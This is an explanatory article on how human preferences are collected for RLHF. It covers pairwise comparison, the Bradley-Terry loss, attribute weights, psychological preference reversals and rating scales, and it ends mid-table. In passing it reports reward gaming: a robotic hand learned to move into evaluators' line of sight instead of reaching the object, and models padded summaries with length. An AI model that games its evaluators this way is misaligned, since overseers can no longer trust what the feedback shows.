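# Eliciting Multi-Dimensional Human Preferences Without Relying on Pairwise Comparisons Alone

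## What a pairwise comparison records and what it leaves out

In AI training, preference elicitation means asking people which outputs they want from a model and using their answers to train it further. It is best known for its use with large language models, which are programs that generate text. A language model first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore add a later stage of training in which people, called annotators, judge the model's responses.

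An elicitation format consists of the question an annotator answers and the kinds of answer allowed. The usual format is the pairwise comparison, in which the annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, counts it among the simplest and most common forms of human feedback. The annotator gives a single overall judgment, but two responses usually differ on several attributes at once. One may be more accurate, for example, and the other clearer or kinder in tone. The annotator has to weigh these attributes against each other, and the recorded choice doesn't show how they did so. Researchers have proposed other formats to capture this missing information.

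### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a system. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number (the reward), and shifts towards whatever earned more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network fitted a reward function to the choices, and the robot trained against that function. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work, a simulated robot learned to do one backflip after another, a behaviour for which no ready-made reward existed.

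Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, collecting 64,832 comparisons. Annotators preferred the summaries of their smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

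Ouyang and colleagues then trained InstructGPT to follow many kinds of instructions, in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, on them. Next, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs to train a reward model. A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote responses to other prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to raise its scores. Annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

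No annotator takes part in that last step. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes the reward model as automating the preference decisions. The model's scores therefore omit anything the annotators' choices failed to convey. New data can correct some of this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated both the reward model and the language model every week with new human feedback. But new feedback leaves out the same information if it is collected in the same format.

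### The Bradley–Terry model

Training on choices requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

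If two options have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred, and the probability for the higher-scoring option approaches 1 as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a medical question, A at 4.0 and B at 3.6. The difference is 0.4, so the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 0.60. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the response the annotator actually chose:

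loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

The loss is −ln 0.60, about 0.51, if the annotator picks A, and −ln 0.40, about 0.91, if the annotator picks B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all recorded choices. Each choice pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the rejected response. A choice the model had given a low probability therefore changes the scores a lot, and one it had given a high probability barely changes them.

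Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each option, as did later work on language models, according to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025). They discarded pairs that the person could not compare. They also assumed a 10 percent chance that any answer was random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 104.0 and 103.6 would fit the same choices as well as 4.0 and 3.6, so a score of 4.0 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues fix the zero point by convention, shifting the reward model's output so that the human-written answers average zero.

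The size of a difference, on the other hand, matters a great deal once the language model starts to train. Stiennon and colleagues give it the following reward for a response y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the response, π₀ is the probability that its starting version gave it, and β sets how strongly departures from the starting version are penalised. The penalty preserves some variety and keeps the model from drifting towards text unlike anything the reward model trained on. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) give the exact solution for β = 1, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^r and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For other values of β, the factor is e^(r/β). At β = 1, the gap of 0.4 between A and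 B makes A about one and a half times as likely, relative to B, as it was before. At β = 0.05, which Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the same gap multiplies A's odds relative to B by e^8, or nearly 3,000. Actual training only approximates this solution, but a modest error in the gap between two scores can still lead to a large difference in behaviour.

### Why comparison became the standard

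Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. Comparing was also quick, at three to five seconds for the average question. Comparisons don't require annotators to share a scale, either. An annotator who never gives more than 5 out of 7 and one who often gives 7s may still agree that A is better than B. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, also presents pairwise comparison as a way to handle inconsistent reward values. Another common argument, which Lambert makes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, is that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. This is a good reason to collect judgments instead of demonstrations, but it supports ratings and rankings just as much as comparisons.

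In the 2017 experiments, a reward function that learned from comparisons did much better on the robotics tasks than one that learned from scores, probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made scores hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better. A program that knew the true reward supplied the feedback in these tests, so they show that comparisons can be easier for a network to fit, but not whether people answer them more reliably.

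People disagree about comparisons fairly often. The annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random choices. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another on 73 percent of a sample. Some of this disagreement must be carelessness, but some may come from readers who noticed the same things about both responses and weighed them differently.

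### One choice, many possible weights

If someone scores the two answers to the medical question from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity and tone, answer A might get (5, 3, 2) because it is correct throughout, passably written and rather cold. Answer B might get (3, 4, 5) because it is clear and kind but contains mistakes. We also assume that an annotator's overall judgment is a weighted sum of these scores. An attribute weight is how much one attribute counts in that sum, and the weights add up to 1.

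| Weights (accuracy, clarity, tone) | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 3.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 4.0 | 1.8 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 3.6 | A |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 3.5 | 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 3.9 | B |

Two annotators with these weights agree on every attribute score and still choose differently. Subtracting B's scores from A's leaves (2, −1, −3). Writing w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights on accuracy, clarity and tone, the choice of A therefore establishes one thing only:

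2w₁ − w₂ − 3w₃ > 0

A is always preferred when the accuracy weight is above 0.6, and B when it is below one third. Between those values, the preference depends on how the remaining weight is split between clarity and tone. If every possible set of weights counts equally, a choice of A eliminates about 73 percent of them and a choice of B about 27 percent.

In real projects, annotators' instructions set the weights only loosely. Stiennon and colleagues listed six attributes of a good summary, including clarity, accuracy and style. They told annotators that attributes nearer the top of the list generally mattered more, but that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading them off. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the two sets of instructions could favour different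 responses. The evaluation instructions also made the weights depend on the topic. Annotators could prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly more truthful one, except where the stakes were high, such as in medical advice.

### Strength, reasons and weights

A choice between two responses doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred one, why they preferred it, or how much weight they gave each attribute. These are easy to confuse, but a format that captures one may not capture the others.

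The simplest thing a pairwise comparison leaves out is the strength of the preference. An annotator with weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) prefers A by 0.4 points, and one with weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) prefers it by 1.6, but both choices appear in the data as "A". Pairwise comparisons are ordinal, meaning they give only an order, whereas cardinal data also gives the size of the differences. A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons still produces scores whose differences have a size. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that size comes from how consistently people choose. If 60 of 100 annotators pick A, the fitted gap is ln(60/40), about 0.41; if 95 do, it is ln(95/5), about 2.94. The gap measures strength only where stronger preferences are also more widely shared. If two answers are identical except for a stray typo, nearly every annotator may choose the clean one even though the typo matters very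 little, while a dangerously wrong dose that half the annotators overlook can produce a much smaller gap.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which pairwise comparisons favour the action with the lower average value. The evaluator always values the first action at 1. The second is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this in only 40 percent of cases and otherwise values it at 0. The first action therefore wins 60 percent of the comparisons, although the second averages at least 4. More comparisons of the same kind would only confirm the wrong answer, and there is a proof that ordinal data cannot resolve trade-offs across different prompts.

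Asking annotators for more than an order helps a reward model only if its loss uses the answers, and in some projects it did not. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, which is close to strength of preference but not the same. The loss used only the direction. The scale did carry usable information, because low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than confident ones, though discarding them made it worse. InstructGPT's annotators rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about such things as invented facts before ranking the responses, but the loss used only the ranking. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces their data to a chosen and a rejected response in this way and stores the ratings separately.

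A pairwise comparison does not record the annotator's reasons, meaning whatever in the two responses led to the choice. Suppose an annotator with weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), who ought to choose B, skims it and rates its tone 3 instead of 5. B's total falls from 3.9 to 3.3, below A's 3.5, so the annotator chooses A. The record is identical to that of an annotator who read carefully and cares most about accuracy. Without the reason, a reward model can only learn which features tend to accompany winning responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names this as a limitation of current methods, which often learn correlations instead of the actual causes of feedback. Length may be one such feature. The models of Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, and differences in length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its counterpart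 without human feedback. *Open Problems* also describes a robotic hand that annotators judged from two-dimensional images. It learned to move into their line of sight to an object instead of towards the object. If the annotators had written "it is reaching the object" as their reason, someone could have checked whether that was true.

Attribute weights describe how an annotator trades one attribute against another, so they can help predict choices between responses that nobody has compared yet. Annotators with weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.55, 0.05) both choose A over B, and both could truthfully explain that A is more accurate. But if they then compare C = (5, 2, 3) and D = (3, 5, 3), the annotator who puts 0.6 on accuracy picks C, 4.0 to 3.4, and the one who puts 0.55 on clarity picks D, 4.1 to 3.25. Neither their choice of A nor their explanation for it would have revealed this disagreement.

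### What many comparisons can recover

Comparisons can reveal the weights if the pairs vary. The annotator who chose A over B and D over C has supplied two inequalities, which together confine the weight on tone to less than about 0.21 and the weight on accuracy to between one third and 0.6. A third and a fourth pair would narrow the range further. Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, treat each choice as a cut through the space of possible weights and describe how to pick the pairs that cut away the most. In their example from a driving simulator, the car drives erratically before any questions, keeps to its lane after 30 and avoids collisions after 70. The pairs have to vary because those that trade accuracy against tone at the same rate all yield the same inequality, even if there are a thousand of them.

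The result depends on knowing the attributes and each response's score on them, and on the overall judgment being a weighted sum with stable weights. An annotator who prefers whichever response wins on more attributes breaks that last condition. Given responses A, B and C with scores (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3), this annotator prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. No set of weights reproduces this cycle, and neither does any reward model that gives each response a single score, as Koriyama and Liang note about cyclic preferences in general. Pooling answers from people with different weights is also a problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a proof that binary choices cannot identify a mixture of reward functions without further context. An ordinary reward model for text starts without attribute scores, so recovering the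 weights from its data would mean recovering the attributes too, which is harder.

### The other formats

Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law". In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers on how people give feedback to learning systems. They consider pairwise comparison a very limited form of feedback and argue for a broader range. The table lists the main alternatives for text and the question an annotator would be asked about the medical answers under each one. A graded comparison is a pairwise comparison that also records how strong the preference is.

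| Format | Question to the annotator | Omission it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good is answer A, from 1 to 7? | Strength, if annotators use the scale alike |
| Graded comparison | Is A slightly better or much better than B? | Strength |
| Ranking | Put these five answers in order, best first. | None directly; one ranking yields many comparisons |
| Attribute-by-attribute judgment | Which answer is more accurate? Which is clearer? Which has the better tone? | Reasons, in part; weights, if the annotator also gives an overall judgment |
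| Stated reasons | Which feature or passage decided your choice? | Reasons |
| Direct trade-off question | How much clarity would you give up for one more point of accuracy? | Attribute weights |

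## What it means for a format to capture preferences better

Whether any of these formats captures preferences better than pairwise comparison depends on the test. At least six tests are in use, and a poor format can pass any one of them.

| Test | How to run it | How a poor format can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | Give several people the same responses and count how often their answers match. | The question is so narrow that everyone answers alike. |
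| Agreement of a person with themselves | Put the same question to the same person again later. | The person remembers the first answer, or rates everything the same. |
| Power to separate close responses | Check whether similar responses get different results, and whether the order holds on a second asking. | The format forbids ties and nobody asks a second time. |
| Prediction of later choices | Use the answers to predict what the same people choose among new responses. | The later choices come from the same format and share its biases. |
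| Quality of the trained model | Train one model on each format's data and have people judge the outputs. | People judge the outputs in the format under test. |
| Cost in time | Record how long each answer takes. | The count ignores how much each answer reveals. |

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare across formats because chance produces different amounts of agreement. Two people who guess at random agree half the time on a pairwise comparison without ties, but only one time in seven on a 7-point rating.

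Suppose ten annotators read the two medical answers, A (more accurate) and B (clearer and kinder). Five have the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) on accuracy, clarity and tone, and five have (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). If the question is "Which answer is more accurate?", all ten say A and agreement is 100 percent. If it is "Which answer is better?", five say A and five say B, so 20 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree, or 44 percent. Later each annotator chooses between two new answers with the same attribute scores as A and B. Based on the accuracy question, we would predict that everyone will choose the more accurate answer, which is correct for five of the ten. Based on the overall question, we would predict all ten choices correctly, if no annotator makes a mistake. A developer who tightens the instructions until annotators agree may, without noticing, make the data worse at predicting their choices.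 This can be sensible if the developer has already decided that accuracy should come first, but then the data reflects the developer's weights more than the annotators'.

### The assumption of a settled preference

The test of prediction, like the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each person has a preference before being asked. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide the usual reasoning into three assumptions: the annotator has a preference about the response, the task captures it, and combining many annotators' answers recovers the true signal where they disagree. If the first two hold, two formats may differ in how noisy they are, but they should not systematically favor different responses. Psychologists have tested that prediction since the late 1960s, mostly with gambles and consumer goods, and it often fails.

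The best-known failure concerns choosing and pricing. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest sum, and the other was less likely to win a large one. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Their average payouts were almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

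The students chose a bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone whose answers both reflect a single underlying value for each bet should ask more for the bet they chose. But 127 of the students (73 percent) asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

Carelessness cannot explain this. In 42.5 percent of all cases, a student chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, while the opposite mismatch occurred in only 3.1 percent. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether students could have had one true preference and sometimes slipped. No rate of slips fitted the data, and under the closest fit the two mismatches would be equally common. The students weren't indifferent either. They had rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose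 the safer bet, their average rating was 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if their prices confirmed it, so a question about strength would not have identified the unstable choices.

A second experiment, with 49 pairs and buying prices instead of selling prices, produced fewer reversals but showed their cause more clearly. The difference in possible losses strongly affected which bet people chose (a correlation of 0.82 across pairs) but not which they priced higher. The ratio of possible winnings affected the prices (0.55) but not the choices (−0.03). The two formats therefore drew different attribute weights from the same people. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people naming a price start from the amount to win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

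The reversals also occurred when the stakes were higher. Fourteen students answered every question three times, then played for real money on a roulette wheel. Six of them reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five more did so sometimes. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

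### Choosing and matching

Some formats ask text annotators for something similar to a price. In a matching question, a person fills in a missing number so that two options become equally good. For example, *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020) asked how many male patients one medical project would have to save to be as attractive as another project.

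A matching answer implies a choice. Suppose one response scores 4 on accuracy and 2 on clarity, and a second scores 3 on accuracy with its clarity left blank. An annotator who fills in 3 to make the two equally good is willing to exchange one point of accuracy for one point of clarity, and so should prefer the second response if its clarity score is 4. However, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic reported that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they match, which psychologists call the prominence effect. If accuracy is the most important attribute, the same annotator may well choose the first response.

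*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports later experiments in which strength-of-preference judgments favoured the most important attribute much as choices do, monetary values behaved like matching, and ratings fell in between. A graded comparison would therefore keep the plain comparison's bias toward the most important attribute, even though it records more information. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes this bias to the goal of the task, since people give that attribute more weight when they try to tell options apart than when they try to make them equal.

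The explanation is still in dispute. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared attractiveness ratings with buying prices for gambles in three experiments and found that the 1988 theory did not fit their data. They proposed that changing the question changes how people combine the attributes, not merely how much weight each one gets. Anyone correcting for the format can adjust the weights if only the weights shift, but if people combine the attributes by a different rule, the weights from one format may have no counterpart in the other.

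### Judging together and judging separately

A format also determines whether people see one option or two. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would offer to candidates for a programming job. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates, and the rest saw only one. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, a later review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), reports the average offers.

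| What students saw | Offer to the experienced candidate | Offer to the candidate with high grades |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The gap of $2,000 in the first row is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.1), but the change between the rows is highly significant. A study of 116 students found the same kind of reversal with second-hand music dictionaries. Students offered more for a dictionary with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for an intact one with 10,000 entries when they saw both, but less when they saw only one.

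Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without something to compare them with. Students knew what a grade of 4.9 meant, but not whether 70 programs was a lot. If this is right, telling people the usual range should remove the reversal, and in one experiment it did. Two CD players differed in capacity and in a distortion figure that few of the 202 participants could interpret. Participants who saw both players offered $228 for the one with less distortion and $204 for the one that held more discs. Those who saw only one player offered $212 for the one with less distortion and $256 for the one that held more discs. When everyone knew the best and worst distortion figures on the market, the player with less distortion got the higher offers whether participants saw one player or both.

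These experiments also complicate the result for gambles, because Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose between two gambles side by side but priced them one at a time. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* varied the task and the presentation independently. People who saw the gambles separately favoured the riskier one whether they were choosing or pricing, and people who saw them together favoured the safer one in both tasks. Part of the apparent effect of the question may therefore come from how many options people see at once.

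Rating one text response at a time is a separate evaluation, while comparing two is a joint evaluation. A layperson who reads a single medical answer can judge its tone but may not know whether the dose is right. Seeing a second answer with a different dose gives them a reason to doubt it. Hsee's account predicts that ratings will underweight accuracy here unless the annotator has reference material. Across four studies, Weaver and Garcia found in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* that people average the pieces of information about an option when they see it alone, but add them up when they see two options together. A mildly useful extra paragraph might therefore lower a strong answer's rating and still help it win a comparison. Neither prediction comes from experiments on language-model responses, although ratings and comparisons of those responses do often disagree.

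### Why conflicts between attributes matter most

If one answer is better on every attribute, it ranks first under any set of positive weights, so a format that shifts the weights doesn't change the order. When attributes conflict, a moderate shift can reverse the order. For example, the annotator with weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) prefers medical answer B. If choosing between the answers raises the weight on accuracy to 0.55, as the prominence effect might, and the other two drop to 0.225 each, A wins by about 3.9 to 3.7. The order reverses once the accuracy weight passes 0.5.

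The psychologists built their pairs to contain such conflicts, usually between options close in overall value, so their reversal rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary pair of responses would reverse. Separate evaluation can also go wrong without such a conflict. Hsee (1998) found that when each person saw only one set of dinnerware, people valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than others valued a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more.

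### Answers without preferences

The experiments so far show that people can express different preferences when asked different questions, but some people may have no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Philip Converse's 1964 work on political surveys, in which the same people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same questions months apart. Such answers are known as non-attitudes. The researchers place annotators' responses on a spectrum that runs from non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, through preferences that people construct on the spot, which carry some, to genuine preferences. Measurement errors, such as a misread task, form a separate category. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out where responses fall on this spectrum before deciding how to combine them, because methods that represent disagreement fairly are of no use if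 the people who disagree have no views.

A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded or the order changes, and it should fit the person's answers on related items. These checks of self-agreement don't detect when two annotators each apply a different meaning of "helpful" consistently. One may take it to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive, and both will look reliable.

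Ghafouri and colleagues applied the checks to two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people score conversations or prompts on long numerical scales. They looked for pairs of similar items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart. These made up 19.9 percent of the 683 candidate pairs in PRISM and 35.7 percent of the 673 in PluriHarms. In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistencies involved exactly the same prompt and response. The researchers classified 25 of those as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model. This breakdown covers only answers that had already failed the check, and it depends on the researchers' judgment of which content could support a preference.

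In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The abstract of *Position* attributes a shift of over 13 points to this filtering, but the analysis reports that figure as the gap between the two groups. If the halves are equal in size and rated the same prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

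The direction of the gap could also be an effect of the scale. Someone who rates almost every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points, so harsh annotators may look consistent only because their ratings are near the top. Inattention seems a less likely cause, since the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. The reversed verdicts show that filtering can change the verdict, but not that the filtered verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Both datasets consist of ratings, and the researchers accept that comparing two concrete responses can be a more direct task, with stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

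### What comparisons hide

Pairwise comparison has a weakness of its own, which Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses mathematically. Xing starts from the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks one response over another. In the Bradley–Terry model this equals the difference between their scores. Xing replaces it with:

log odds = default + attention × true difference in value

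The true difference is what the annotator would find after considering everything relevant. Attention is the fraction of that difference that affects the choice, and the default is the effect of habits such as liking a familiar format. With no default, a true difference of 0.2 at attention 1 gives log odds of 0.2, or a 55 percent chance of picking the better response. A true difference of 2 at attention 0.1 also gives 55 percent. The Bradley–Terry model treats the responses as close in value in both cases, but they are close only in the first. In the second, they differ greatly in a way that few people notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer.

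Uneven attention can even put responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People barely notice what makes A better than the others, but easily see that B is better than C. With one set of numbers that fits the example, A beats B 60 percent of the time, A beats C 60 percent of the time and B beats C 88 percent of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but fitting Bradley–Terry scores to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C, because B's large margin over C raises its score above A's. More comparisons would not help, because Xing proves that, without further restrictions on attention and defaults, the same choice probabilities are compatible with any set of true values.

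Attention also affects the total time a format requires. When the difference between two responses is small, the number of comparisons needed to tell which is better is inversely proportional to the square of attention, so halving attention requires four times as many comparisons. A format that doubled both attention and the time per answer would therefore need half the total time.

There is suggestive evidence that this happens in real data. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, cycles, which no single score per model can reproduce, made up 4.2 percent of the variation, against 2.5 percent expected from chance (p = 0.008). The misfit reduces predictive accuracy very little, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that pooling voters and prompts can also produce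 cycles.

A second dataset contains 31,854 judgments of which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the right answer was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, out of a maximum of one bit, and almost none about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Annotation platforms could easily record response times, but the same pattern may not hold when people read long answers.

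### Whether choosing is the right reference

People using AI systems only sometimes choose between responses. Someone may request two drafts and keep one, but a person who asks about a medicine usually gets a single answer and reads it with nothing to compare it to, which is closer to a rating than to a comparison. This weakens the argument that pairwise comparisons should be the standard for judging other formats because users also choose. Training also depends on the size of the gap between two scores, which a single choice doesn't record.

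Side-by-side comparison can be better than rating for finding errors, even though rating is closer to how patients read answers, one at a time. A patient who overlooks a wrong dose is still harmed by it. If a second answer helps annotators notice the error, comparison is the better format for that purpose. Its advantage is then the information it gives annotators, and a rating with a reliable reference text beside it might work as well.

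This makes it hard to choose a final test. If developers judge trained models by pairwise comparison, a format that overweights the most important attribute in the training data will look successful because the evaluation has the same bias. Developers can avoid this by measuring an outcome that doesn't depend on any of the formats, such as whether readers of an answer go on to take the right dose, but many qualities of text have no such outcome.

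Researchers can also show people their conflicting answers and ask them to decide. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this with 11 of the students who had played for money. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed only after the experimenter explained that someone could repeatedly take money from them by selling them the riskier bet at their own high price, swapping it for the safer one and buying that back for less. The last two kept their answers and insisted that both answers expressed how they really felt.

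## Rating each response on a scale

A rating is a score for one response on a fixed scale, and an annotator can give it without seeing a second response. A common format is the Likert scale, which has a few ordered points. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-point scale on which 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. A slider has many more positions, such as every whole number from 0 to 100.

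White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that someone who compares two poor options can't say that both are bad. Someone who rates each option can, so a developer can use ratings to discard every response below a given score, which pairwise comparisons alone don't allow.

### From ratings to a reward model

A reward model learns from ratings by regression, which means predicting a number as closely as possible. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescale ratings from 1 to 7 so that they lie between 0 and 1, and then train with a squared error:

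loss = (s(r) − a)², where s(r) = 1 / (1 + e^−r)

Here r is the reward model's score for the response, a is the rescaled rating, and s maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an annotator rates the two medical answers from earlier, giving A a 6 and B a 5. If rescaling turns 1 into 0 and 7 into 1, their ratings become 0.83 and 0.67. A reward model that scores both answers at 1.0 predicts 0.73 for each, which is too low for A and too high for B. Training raises A's score and lowers B's until they reach about 1.61 and 0.69, where both losses are zero.

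Each response therefore has its own target, whereas the Bradley–Terry model fits only the difference between two scores. Wang and colleagues leave out the squeezing step and fit the ratings from 0 to 4 directly. Their regression models' scores usually stay within that range and can be read on the same scale. Their best model trained on comparisons has no fixed range, and gave scores between −33.50 and 2.65 to the responses in one benchmark.

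The squared error assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is equal to the step from 6 to 7, although the annotators have only put the points in order. It also pulls the prediction towards the average rating. If five annotators give a response 7 and five give it 3, the reward model learns 5, as it would if all ten had given it 5.

### Personal scales, bunching and ties

Annotators use the same scale differently. Suppose a strict annotator would give answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, while a lenient one would give them a 7 and a 6. Both prefer A by one point. If both rate both answers, A has the higher average, 5.5 to 4.5. But if the strict annotator rates only A and the lenient one rates only B, A gets a 4 and B gets a 6, and the reward model learns the wrong order. Asking either annotator to compare the two answers avoids this problem, because both would choose A.

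A developer can correct for strictness by subtracting each annotator's average rating, but this requires many ratings per person and a similar mix of responses for everyone. Otherwise, an annotator who received unusually bad responses looks strict. Annotators may also use different numbers of points of the scale, which subtraction doesn't fix. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people chose how many points to use when rating clips of simulated robots, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. One person's scale can also drift during a project, for instance because they get tired or the responses improve.

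Ratings also tend to bunch near the top. In the data of Bansal and colleagues, about 80 percent of ratings were above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Human annotators gave many responses a perfect 7, while an AI annotator, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did so less than 5 percent of the time and mostly chose 5 or 6. The researchers take the high ratings as a sign that the responses were good, which may be right, but the bunching leaves few points for telling good responses apart. Two unrelated responses would tie one time in seven if annotators spread their ratings evenly over all seven points, but one time in three if they spread them evenly over only three.

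Ties do limited harm to regression because the reward model still learns how good both responses are. Ties matter more when a developer wants to know which of two good responses to imitate.

### Scores and comparisons on seven tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) compared the two formats in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven tasks on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers. The researchers randomly assigned workers either to give every item a number or to pick the item with the higher number from each pair. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had scored higher, counting ties as half an error.

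| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
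| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
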